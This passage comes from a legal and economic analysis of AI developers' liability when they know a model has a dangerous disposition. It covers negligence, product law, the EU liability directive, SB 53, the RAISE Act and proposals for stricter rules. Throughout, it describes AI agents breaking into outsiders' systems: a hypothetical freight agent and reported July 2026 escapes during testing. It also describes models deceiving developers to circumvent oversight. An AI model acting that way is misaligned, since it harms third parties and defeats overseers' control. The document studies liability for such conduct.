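A court hearing the warehouse's claim today would probably apply the ordinary law on carelessness and defective products, rather than ask whether the agent was more like an ox or a tiger. None of the main laws governing AI developers in the United States and the European Union makes a developer strictly liable because it knew of a model's dangerous disposition. But that knowledge can still help a victim prove carelessness, defeat a defence or increase the damages.

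### Negligence

In an American negligence claim, an evaluation result first helps to show that the harm was foreseeable. A developer whose tests recorded two break-ins in 1,000 runs would struggle to argue that a third was unforeseeable. A victim without that record could still show foreseeability by citing the widely reported attacks of July 2026, but news about other companies' models is weaker evidence than the developer's own test results for the model that caused the harm.

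The victim must also prove a breach, meaning that the developer failed to take a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this test as an inequality. A defendant who did not take a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss.

Suppose the freight agent does 500 tasks a year in which it might break into an outside system, and it does so in 0.2% of them. The developer should expect about one break-in a year, costing 1,000,000. If blocking the agent's access costs 50,000 a year and stops nine break-ins in ten, it prevents 900,000 of expected harm, so leaving it out is careless. If a second safeguard would cost 300,000 a year and prevent at most the remaining 100,000, the developer need not install it. With only the first safeguard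 in place, the developer owes nothing for the break-in that still happens about once in ten years, even though it knew that one would probably come, whereas the New York owner of a dog known to bite would have to pay.

Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and the developer can dispute the figure for P by arguing that the test was contrived. Still, an evaluation gives claimants an estimate that is missing in most accident cases. In California, claimants can also cite a legislative finding in SB 53, the state's 2025 law on advanced AI, that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks" (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). The finding fits Hand's approach, though it is a statement of intent and creates no right to sue.

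### Defective designs and missing warnings

American law separately imposes strict liability for defective products. Courts have not settled whether it covers AI models, because they developed it for physical goods. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in a chatbot app rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling remains an early trial court decision.

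If a model is a product, its design is defective under the Restatement (Third) when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. A developer's evaluations can reveal the risk and, when the developer has tested several versions of a model, may also document the alternative. For example, a claimant could point to the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic trained but did not release, which did slightly better on Anthropic's disposition tests. Anthropic could answer that the difference was within the usual variation.

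This test is strict mostly in name, since a jury in a negligence case also considers foreseeable risks and reasonable alternatives. California goes further. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, whatever its maker knew. It is also defective if the maker cannot prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. A developer could be liable for a defective model under either part of the test, whether it had tested the model carefully or not at all.

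The developer's knowledge matters more in a claim for failure to warn. California requires a manufacturer to warn of risks that it knew about or that the best scientific knowledge available would have revealed. Hiding the finding about the freight agent would breach this duty, and the warehouse could win if it showed that a warning would have led the deployer to block the agent's access. If the developer had published the finding and the deployer had read it, the claim would probably fail. But under the rule for tame animals, publishing the finding does not reduce what the developer owes.

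### Punitive damages

A company that ignores an evaluation can have to pay far more than the victim's loss, because American courts sometimes award punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim. The closest precedent is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981). Ford's own crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions, but the company sold the car without making inexpensive safety changes. In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a motorway and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto's driver died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. The jury awarded him $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld the lower figure.

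Crash tests, like AI evaluations, are experiments that a maker runs before anyone gets hurt. Ford's tests showed that the company had gone ahead with its design knowing the danger. They did not make Ford strictly liable, since the design was defective whether or not Ford had tested it.

To get punitive damages in California, a claimant must now prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes a wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety, but an officer, director or managing agent of the company must have had that state of mind. OpenAI's account of the weeks before the Hugging Face attack would therefore matter. The company says the leaders in charge of handling incidents did not understand the warning signs. If that is true, a claimant might prove negligence and still get no punitive damages.

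### The suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). Florida had sued in June. The eight states allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages users to harm themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI misled consumers by failing to disclose known risks.

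Some of the allegations concern strangers. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states also allege that the danger from rogue agents was foreseeable, and that OpenAI led people to believe its safety testing was adequate while undermining safety for profit. These allegations have not been proven. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, and that its review of misaligned models has found nothing close to the July attack. Fortune also notes that all the allegations may date from before August, when the company introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections.

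The states are suing under consumer protection laws, which require them to compare what OpenAI told the public with what was true, so an internal evaluation can matter even if the disposition it revealed never injured anyone. Arizona's statute allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was of a prohibited kind. This test resembles constructive knowledge, except that it concerns the company's own conduct towards consumers.

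These suits would do little for a company like Hugging Face, because a business hacked by someone else's agent did not buy ChatGPT on the strength of a misleading statement. The states want court orders, civil penalties and damages, and some also want limits on self-improving models that developers cannot show to be aligned with human values. The cases may also end without a ruling on what OpenAI knew. In August Meta settled similar claims by nearly every state for $18 billion, ending a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media.

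Private claimants rely more on negligence and product liability law. OpenAI faces dozens of such suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In one of the best known, filed in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, alleged defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They also alleged that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company had cut short its safety testing before releasing the model he used. OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had misused the product. If the allegation about the messages is true, it concerns knowledge that a particular user was in danger, which is easier to connect to his death than an average rate measured in a test.

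### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under AB 316, in force in California since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Danaher made much the same point about the runaway horse.

A claimant must still prove that the defendant lacked ordinary care, or rely on another ground of liability, because the statute does not itself require the defendant to pay. The California Senate Judiciary Committee considered the bill alongside the existing rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. The defendant may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

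If the warehouse sued the freight agent's developer in California, AB 316 would prevent the developer from arguing that the agent chose to break in. The developer could still argue that the deployer had given the agent passwords it didn't need, or that no reasonable developer would have foreseen a break-in. The argument about foreseeability might succeed if the developer's evaluations had found no problems, but probably not if they had recorded two bad runs. AB 316 therefore makes a developer's knowledge more important in practice, because a defendant that can no longer blame the machine is more likely to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

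### The European Union's new product rules

A maker's knowledge matters less under European product law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without fault for certain kinds of damage caused by defective products. Software is a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and the directive's introduction says that the provider of an AI system should count as its manufacturer. A company that sells another developer's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer.

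A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Several details of the law suit AI models well. A manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe, so publishing its finding would do little to protect the freight agent's developer from liability. A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective, so a person harmed by one copy of a model would not have to prove again a defect already proven in another copy.

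A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect came from software or an update under its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The directive treats a manufacturer as being in control while it can supply updates, so the developer of a hosted model is responsible for dispositions that a later update introduces. Someone who substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. They are not liable if they prove that the defect lies in a part they did not affect, which is close to the limit that the Supreme Court of Louisiana put on the owners of the borrowed ladder.

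#### How a claimant proves the defect

The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Under the directive, if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose the evidence it has. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. The evidence can include documents that the developer has to create by compiling its records, so a court could require a readable summary of relevant test results instead of several million transcripts. If the developer refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

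The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. When technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or the causal link, the claimant need only show that it is likely, and the court will presume it unless the developer rebuts the presumption. She does not have to explain how the model works internally, so Lior's worry about systems whose decisions nobody can explain is less serious here.

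#### Risks that science could not detect

A developer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The directive refers to the most advanced objective knowledge accessible, so the developer's own ignorance is irrelevant. If a published evaluation method would have revealed the disposition, a developer that never used the method, or used it carelessly and found nothing, cannot rely on this defence. A developer that found the disposition cannot rely on it either, because the defect was discoverable.

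The relevant period can include the whole time the product is under the manufacturer's control. Suppose a developer releases a hosted model in 2027, when no test can detect a certain disposition, and researchers publish such a test in 2028. If the model does harm in 2029, the developer will struggle to rely on the limits of testing in 2027. It is less clear how courts would treat a disposition that appears once in 10 million runs, if testers know how to look for it but may not be able to afford enough runs to find it. The developer could argue that nobody could have discovered it in practice, and the victim would reply that the method existed and the developer lacked only the budget. Countries may remove this defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

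#### Victims and losses outside the directive

The directive's main weakness is the narrow range of losses it covers. It compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and any data used professionally. If the freight agent wiped a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of restoring them, unless they could restore them from a backup for free. The warehouse could claim nothing if the agent wiped its stock records.

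Purely financial loss is outside the directive too. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts such losses with injuries to people, for which companies that sell agents under their own brand are strictly liable, and gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear its AI agent's losses. Shambaugh could not have used the directive for an attack on his reputation. Hugging Face could not use it either, because Hugging Face is a company, and OpenAI could also argue that it had never put the research model on the market. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects.

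#### When the rules apply

The directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It is unclear how many will meet the deadline. A victim normally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until national law implements it. Until then, courts can only interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows, and a victim who loses out may have a claim against the state.

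The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, so most of the models in use this month fall under it. A substantial update can bring an old model under the new rules, because the updated version counts as newly supplied.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

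The European Commission also proposed a directive on fault-based liability for AI in 2022, which would have helped with some claims that product law leaves out. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence. If the claimant proved that the defendant had broken a duty of care, the court could also have presumed that the breach led to the AI's harmful output. A company such as the warehouse could have used these rules. But a developer that knew of a disposition and took reasonable care still would not have been liable.

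The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a parliamentary debate in October 2026 in which Socialists and Greens called for new legislation and the centre-right said the AI Act was enough. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability law that also covers testing and development, the stage when the July attack took place. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei discusses the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system.

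For now, a European business harmed by an AI agent must rely mainly on its own country's law. In France, it might have to argue about custody of software. In Germany, it would usually have to prove fault without the presumptions in the withdrawn proposal.

### Duties to test and report

Other laws require developers to look for dangers and tell the authorities about them. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, a category aimed at the most capable models, must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks. California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced models and places extra duties on large companies. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. Illinois has also passed such a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

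| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties apply; the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 | Without undue delay | 3% of yearly worldwide sales, or €15 million if that is more |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury | $1 million per violation |
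| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The first serious test of the AI Act concerns the escapes of July 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission sent both companies requests for information in October and could open formal investigations this month or in January. The Act exempts research, and both companies were running tests when their models attacked outsiders. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of internal research, but lawyers dispute whether the Act requires them to. Any fine would go to public funds, not to the companies the models hacked.

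The AI Act may help some victims indirectly. If a court treats the Act's duty to evaluate a model as a mandatory product safety requirement, a developer that skipped the evaluation would face a presumption under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive that its product was defective. Nobody yet knows whether courts will read the two laws this way.

European guidance also covers who inside a company should know about a risk. The code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way of showing compliance with the Act. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies following the code must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance, and must give the people responsible access to information. If OpenAI had given one person clear ownership of the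 risk that agents would escape, an alert on 27 June should have reached that person. If a company adopts such a system and a warning still doesn't reach the person responsible, the company will find it harder to argue that the failure was reasonable.

#### California and New York

SB 53 is a milder successor to SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, 2025). Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents.

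The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A tendency to overwrite a stranger's stock records would fall far below that threshold. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, that can count as a critical safety incident in itself, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. The developer doesn't have to report deception in such an evaluation as an incident, although it may have to describe the result in its risk assessment.

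The duties in Public.Law's text of *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* mainly concern a model's capabilities. A large developer must explain how it assesses whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and must publish summaries of the assessment results before or at release. The duties also concern a model's dispositions, because the developer's framework must cover the risk that a model it uses internally will circumvent oversight. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. They may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

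Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting*, a developer's 72 hours to report a critical safety incident start when it determines that one has occurred, or when it learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. The second trigger is like "reason to know" in the Restatements. A developer that has read an alarming transcript cannot delay the deadline by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion, but the 72 hours probably do not start while the transcript is unread.

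On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit to enforce the RAISE Act, and large developers must register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). California's attorney general also enforces the civil penalties in that state (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

The New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations* bars victims from suing for a violation of the RAISE Act and lets a developer argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. A developer might claim that the model's own independence was such a factor, a defense that California's AB 316 would forbid. However, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* preserves every remedy under existing law, so the warehouse could still sue for negligence in New York and use the published test results as evidence of what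 the developer knew.

The reports that go only to the authorities are harder to obtain. New York and California exempt incident reports and assessments of internal risks from their public records laws, according to Counsel Stack. A victim can ask a court to order the developer to produce the underlying evaluations, but only after filing a lawsuit, and she may have to decide whether to sue without knowing what the tests found.

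## Whether known dispositions should bring stricter liability

The known-disposition rule would go further than current law. A party that knows a model has a dangerous disposition would be strictly liable for harm caused by that disposition, as the owner of a dog known to bite is in New York.

### The terms of the rule

The rule would apply to developers and deployers that have some control over the model, so a university laboratory that found the disposition in someone else's model would not be liable. A developer or deployer would be liable only if it knew about the disposition, and what the employees in charge of the model knew would count as its own knowledge.

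The developer must know of a disposition, not just an ability, so a high score on a hacking test would not be enough. A workable standard that doesn't require certainty is the Restatements' "reason to know", applied to the results the developer already has. A break-in that recurs in a realistic test would meet this standard, even at a rate of two in 1,000, but one strange run that nobody can reproduce would not. The finding would carry over to later versions of the model until the developer retested them. Otherwise every update would end the stricter liability, as selling a warned ox did in Jewish law.

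Liability under this rule would cover only the kind of harm that the evidence indicated, in similar circumstances, and only after the party had time to act. If the freight agent's developer knows that the agent breaks into systems when a document is missing, the developer pays for the harm to the warehouse's records, however good its safeguards were. It does not pay under this rule if the agent libels a supplier. Maimonides excused the owner of a warned ox who took ordinary care, and would have excused the developer in both cases on the same ground.

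### Why knowledge might justify it

A developer that has seen its agent break into other systems can retrain it, restrict it, warn customers, raise the price to cover future claims or keep it off the market. The warehouse can do none of this, because it has never heard of the agent. Like the monkey's keeper in *May v Burdett*, a company that releases a model after reading an evaluation that found it dangerous has also chosen to expose strangers to that danger for its own benefit.

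Negligence law gives little weight to the choice to undertake a risky activity at all. When the driver of a large SUV hits someone, a court considers whether he was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a big car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts to be equally narrow about AI. A developer that runs the usual tests and adds the usual safeguards will probably escape liability when someone gets past those safeguards, even if its engineers knew this was likely. Under the known-disposition rule, the developer would have to count the expected harm when deciding whether to release the model at all.

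These arguments apply almost as well to a developer that could easily have discovered the disposition but decided not to look, since it too could have prevented the harm and chose to go ahead.

### The price of finding out

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a dangerous disposition. If it does, the expected harm to strangers is $50 million. A fix would cost $15 million and cut that harm to $5 million. A test costing $1 million would show for certain whether the model has the disposition.

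If only actual knowledge triggers liability, a developer that does not test pays nothing, because it never learns of the problem. A developer that tests pays $1 million and, one time in five, finds a problem that costs it another $20 million, of which $15 million is for the fix and $5 million is for the remaining harm. Its expected cost is $1 million + 0.2 × $20 million = $5 million, which it can save by not testing. Strangers then face an expected loss of 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million.

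If the developer has to pay whether or not it knew, not testing costs it that $10 million. Testing still costs $5 million, and installing the fix without testing would cost $16 million, so the developer tests.

The knowledge rule works well once the developer has the result, since spending $20 million is better than owing $50 million. It fails before then, because the developer can avoid getting the result, usually through several decisions about how many scenarios to try, how many runs to pay for and how many transcripts to search. The rule gives the developer a reason to stop at the first clean result.

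Economists have studied the general problem since *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992). *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises the finding that strict liability leads people to learn about the risks they create and to take care exactly as much as is best for society. Under negligence, the outcome depends on details such as whether a court can hold someone liable for failing to investigate.

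Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued in the same year that a negligence rule can encourage too much investigation. Suppose a court would hold a developer that had not tested liable for leaving the disposition in place, but would excuse one that had installed the fix. Before counting the cost of the test, testing would save the developer 10 − 0.2 × 15 = $7 million, but would save the developer and strangers together only 10 − 0.2 × 20 = $6 million. The developer would therefore buy a test priced at $6.5 million, although it would be worth only $6 million to society.

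#### Chemicals and product risks

Chemical manufacturers offer some evidence that companies do avoid looking for dangers in their products. Wagner (1997) reported in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce, and held American courts partly responsible. Victims had to produce research linking the chemical to their disease, and nobody but the manufacturer was likely to do that research, so a manufacturer that did none could usually avoid liability. A study that found a danger gave victims' lawyers evidence, and even an exemplary testing programme did not reliably protect the manufacturer from liability.

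These manufacturers benefited because victims had difficulty proving causation, not because liability depended on the manufacturers' knowledge. That difficulty should be smaller when an AI agent breaks into a computer system, because the intrusion usually leaves logs. It may be just as great when a chatbot reinforces someone's delusions over several months. The 80% figure also cannot show how much of the ignorance was due to liability, since Wagner blames failures in markets and regulation too.

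Disclosure duties can discourage testing in a similar way. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If a company may withhold bad results, buyers cannot tell whether its silence means that it found a danger or that it never tested, so it loses fewer sales after a bad result than it would if it had to publish. Fewer companies therefore test when disclosure is mandatory. Either policy can be better for society, depending on how much testing the duty discourages. Under strict liability, the choice between them makes no difference in the model, because buyers who know they will be compensated need not worry about the risk.

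Polinsky and Shavell were concerned with harm to buyers. The warehouse did not buy the agent and would gain nothing from reading a safety report on it, but a deployer could use the report to restrict what the agent can reach. Under the known-disposition rule, however, a deployer that reads the report becomes strictly liable itself, so it has a reason not to read it.

AI developers usually have commercial reasons to test as well. Suppose the disposition would cost the developer money in lost customers and emergency repairs, and the fix would cut that loss by nine-tenths, as it does the harm to strangers. If the loss without the fix would be more than about $28 million, the developer will test even under the actual-knowledge rule. A model that lies to its users could easily cost its developer that much. The loss is less likely to be that large when a model occasionally harms people who are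 not customers, who are the people the animal rules protect.

### Ways to repair the rule

One fix is to accept constructive knowledge, as New York does for dogs. A developer that didn't test would then expect to pay $10 million times the chance that a court attributes the knowledge to it, so it would test only if it thought that chance was above one half. It might well think the chance is lower, because the victim would have to persuade the court that a reasonable developer would have tried this particular scenario.

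Courts would also need to excuse some ignorance. Wagner separates questions that science cannot answer from questions that nobody has paid to answer, and objects that courts held both kinds of ignorance against victims. Her article quotes an estimate that it would take six million rodents, half of them exposed and half for comparison, to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. Running a model on a short task three million times is far easier, so AI developers should have fewer excuses of this kind. Three million runs of a task that takes a day may still be impractical.

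Legislators could instead require the test, as European law does for the most capable models. The expected fine for not testing would have to exceed $5 million to change the developer's decision in the example. If regulators caught half of violators, the fine itself would have to exceed $10 million. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a single fine under that law would be too small.

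Required tests also tend to be narrow. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American bicycle manufacturers must test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress manufacturers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic. An AI developer could pass every required test and still have a reason not to look further.

Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, proposes using liability law to fill such gaps. Building on Alexandra Lahav's idea of a "knowledge remedy", Wagner argues that corporations should have to disclose what they know and investigate what they have deliberately left unknown. After the freight agent's first break-in, for example, a court might order its developer to find out what circumstances would lead the agent to break in again, which would help later victims more than the first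 one.

A third repair is for courts to presume that a developer knew of the disposition if it did not test adequately. Not testing would then cost the developer the full $10 million, so it would test. But it is hard to decide what counts as adequate. Suppose any test avoids the presumption, and the developer finds one that costs $100,000 and detects the disposition only one time in ten. Using it would cost the developer 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 = $0.5 million, and strangers would still face $9 million in expected harm from the cases it missed. Someone other than the developer would therefore have to set the testing standard, and probably check that the developer met it.

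Legislators could also protect developers that test and disclose. Protection alone cannot repair the rule, because even complete immunity would leave a developer that tests $1 million worse off than one that does not, and it would remove any reason to pay for the fix. Narrower protection would excuse the remaining harm if the developer had tested, published the result and installed the fix. Combined with the presumption, this would reduce what a developer that tests pays to $4 million, but strangers would bear the other $1 million. Since the presumption already makes testing worthwhile, it seems better to leave compensation unchanged and protect these developers only from punitive damages.

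The table compares these rules, in millions of dollars of expected cost to the developer.

| Rule | Does not test | Tests, and fixes what it finds | Will it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge only | 0 | 5 | No |
| Constructive knowledge, if a court would attribute it 30% of the time | 3 | 5 | No |
| Actual knowledge, plus a $12 million fine that half of offenders pay | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| Presumption against the untested | 10 | 5 | Yes |
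| The same presumption, with the remaining harm excused | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| Strict liability whatever the developer knew | 10 | 5 | Yes |

The presumption and full strict liability produce the same figures only because the test is assumed to be perfect. Suppose the best accepted test misses the disposition one time in five. There is then a 4% chance that the model has the disposition and passes anyway, which means $2 million in expected harm. Under the presumption, strangers bear that loss. A better test that caught these cases would reduce total costs by $1.2 million, but the developer would have to spend another $0.8 million on fixes and remaining harm, so it has no reason to develop one. Under full strict liability, the developer bears the $2 million and would pay up to $1.2 million for the better test. This difference matters a great deal for AI because the tests still miss so much.

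### Strict liability for every frontier model

Weil would drop the knowledge requirement. American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon activities, such as blasting with dynamite, that can create large risks even when people are careful. Weil argues that courts should treat the development of frontier AI, the most advanced models, the same way. Nobody yet knows how to make these models reliably safe, so a developer can follow best practice and still cause a disaster. Developers also know more about their models than regulators do, and Weil expects them to use that knowledge if they have to pay for the harm. In a 2024 article, Renee Henson also defended strict liability for catastrophic harm by AI models on the ground that the activity is abnormally dangerous.

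Weil does not expect this to slow useful work much. If a model's benefits exceed its risks, the developer and its customers should be willing to cover the claims and carry on. Liability would hold them back only when the expected harm came close to the benefits, which is when Weil thinks they ought to be cautious.

Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), replies that developers do not collect all the benefits of what they make. Suppose a medical chatbot is worth $5 million a year to the public, but its developer earns only $1 million a year from it, and its mistakes do $2 million of harm a year to patients. The chatbot makes society $3 million a year better off. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm, lose $1 million a year, and either withdraw the chatbot or train it to refuse most questions about doses.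 Ramakrishnan says liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market in this way.

In response, Weil proposes paying developers a separate subsidy for the public benefits. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work, because a general subsidy does not change the developer's incentive in a particular case. A developer whose chatbot declines to discuss doses avoids the liability and still receives the subsidy. To change that incentive, the government would have to pay for specific useful answers, which would be very hard to administer. For general-purpose models, Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger than Weil's, but it has much less force when the behaviour has no public benefit, such as breaking into a warehouse's records.

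Strict liability could also make developers pay for harm that other people cause. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet, and a university that carelessly fine-tunes a sound model so that it makes bad diagnoses. Few courts would want to hold the original developer liable in either case. The known-disposition rule would not hold the developer liable, because neither model had a dangerous disposition when it was released.

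American precedent is another obstacle. Under the Restatement (Third), an activity in common use cannot be abnormally dangerous, and Ramakrishnan expects models with dangerous capabilities to become common soon. The judges in Burma reasoned similarly about working elephants. Courts have also generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them. A legislature could override both rules, but it would still have to decide which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid unaided probably qualifies. A model that can find flaws in complicated software is a harder case, because defenders need that ability too.

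#### Which dispositions should count

The medical chatbot is also a problem for the known-disposition rule. Every diagnostic system has an error rate, and a responsible developer measures it. If a known error rate counted as a dangerous disposition, the rule would impose strict liability on every careful developer of medical AI and spare those who never measured their error rates.

Ramakrishnan proposes letting a victim's negligence claim go to a jury, without further proof of carelessness, when a model behaves much as a person committing a crime or an intentional wrong would, or when it clearly falls short of the safety that people may legitimately expect. The first of these conditions could also limit which dispositions trigger strict liability. A tendency to break into systems, defraud people or blackmail them would count, while a tendency to make plausible but mistaken diagnoses would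 remain a matter for negligence. This limit would also avoid the weakness in the Washington ram case, because breaking into a warehouse's systems is wrong even if every rival agent does it just as often.

### Changing negligence and product law instead

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule but make it easier for victims to use. In addition to the proposal about juries, Ramakrishnan would have courts allow claims for financial and emotional harm when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. That could help Shambaugh, and the warehouse if it lost sales instead of records. Neither change depends on what the developer knew, so a developer would gain less by staying ignorant. A developer that expected juries to side with victims more than half the time would run the test in the example.

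Even so, Ramakrishnan concludes that the threat of liability will discourage developers from investigating new risks and disclosing them. Shavell's result suggests that strict liability should not have this effect, but it assumes that victims can prove who caused the harm. If a developer's own research supplies that proof, or evidence for punitive damages, the developer has a reason to avoid the research under any liability rule. Wagner (2004) adds that companies that assess their risks may attract extra regulation. For these reasons, Ramakrishnan wants a government body or neutral experts to make sure that developers investigate properly, whatever the courts do.

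A smaller change would be to relax the foreseeability requirement. A victim would have to show only that some harm of this general type was to be expected from an AI agent, not that anyone could have expected this agent to search a stranger's warehouse for a delivery note. A developer could no longer defend itself by saying that it had no test results suggesting such behaviour. But a developer that took reasonable care would still owe nothing, so the change would make it easier for the first victim to prove foreseeability but would not help victims harmed despite sensible precautions.

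The Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a model bill for American states that would make a similar change in product law. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, and would attribute harmful outputs to the product whether or not anyone had foreseen them. The developer could not argue that the model had acted autonomously.

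A victim would still have to show that the model was defective under the state's existing law. The court would consider whether people could really have stopped the model, whether the developer had reasonable safety procedures, and whether its testing before release was thorough and independent enough. For six years, developers would have to keep their test results and records of any decision to release a model despite a known risk. If the records were missing, the court could assume they would have counted against the developer. This is a milder form of the presumption against the untested, with the advantage that it covers bad tests as well as missing ones.

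Knowledge would affect liability in two ways. A model could be defective if the developer "knew or should have known" of a risk and did not give an adequate warning. When several companies shared liability, the court would divide the loss partly according to how much each could learn about the model's behaviour. The victim could collect the full amount from any of them, and a developer could not pass its share on to customers by contract.

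The bill would protect victims less than strict liability would. A developer that tested well, installed every reasonable safeguard and released the freight agent anyway might persuade a court in many states that the agent was not defective. But the bill would be hard on developers when others modify their systems. Routine fine-tuning by a customer would not relieve the original developer of liability, nor would a modification that the developer should have known its release would make possible. A company that published open weights could be liable for a disposition someone else trained into a copy, unless it proved that the change was substantial and unforeseeable and had caused the harm.

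### Losses too large to pay

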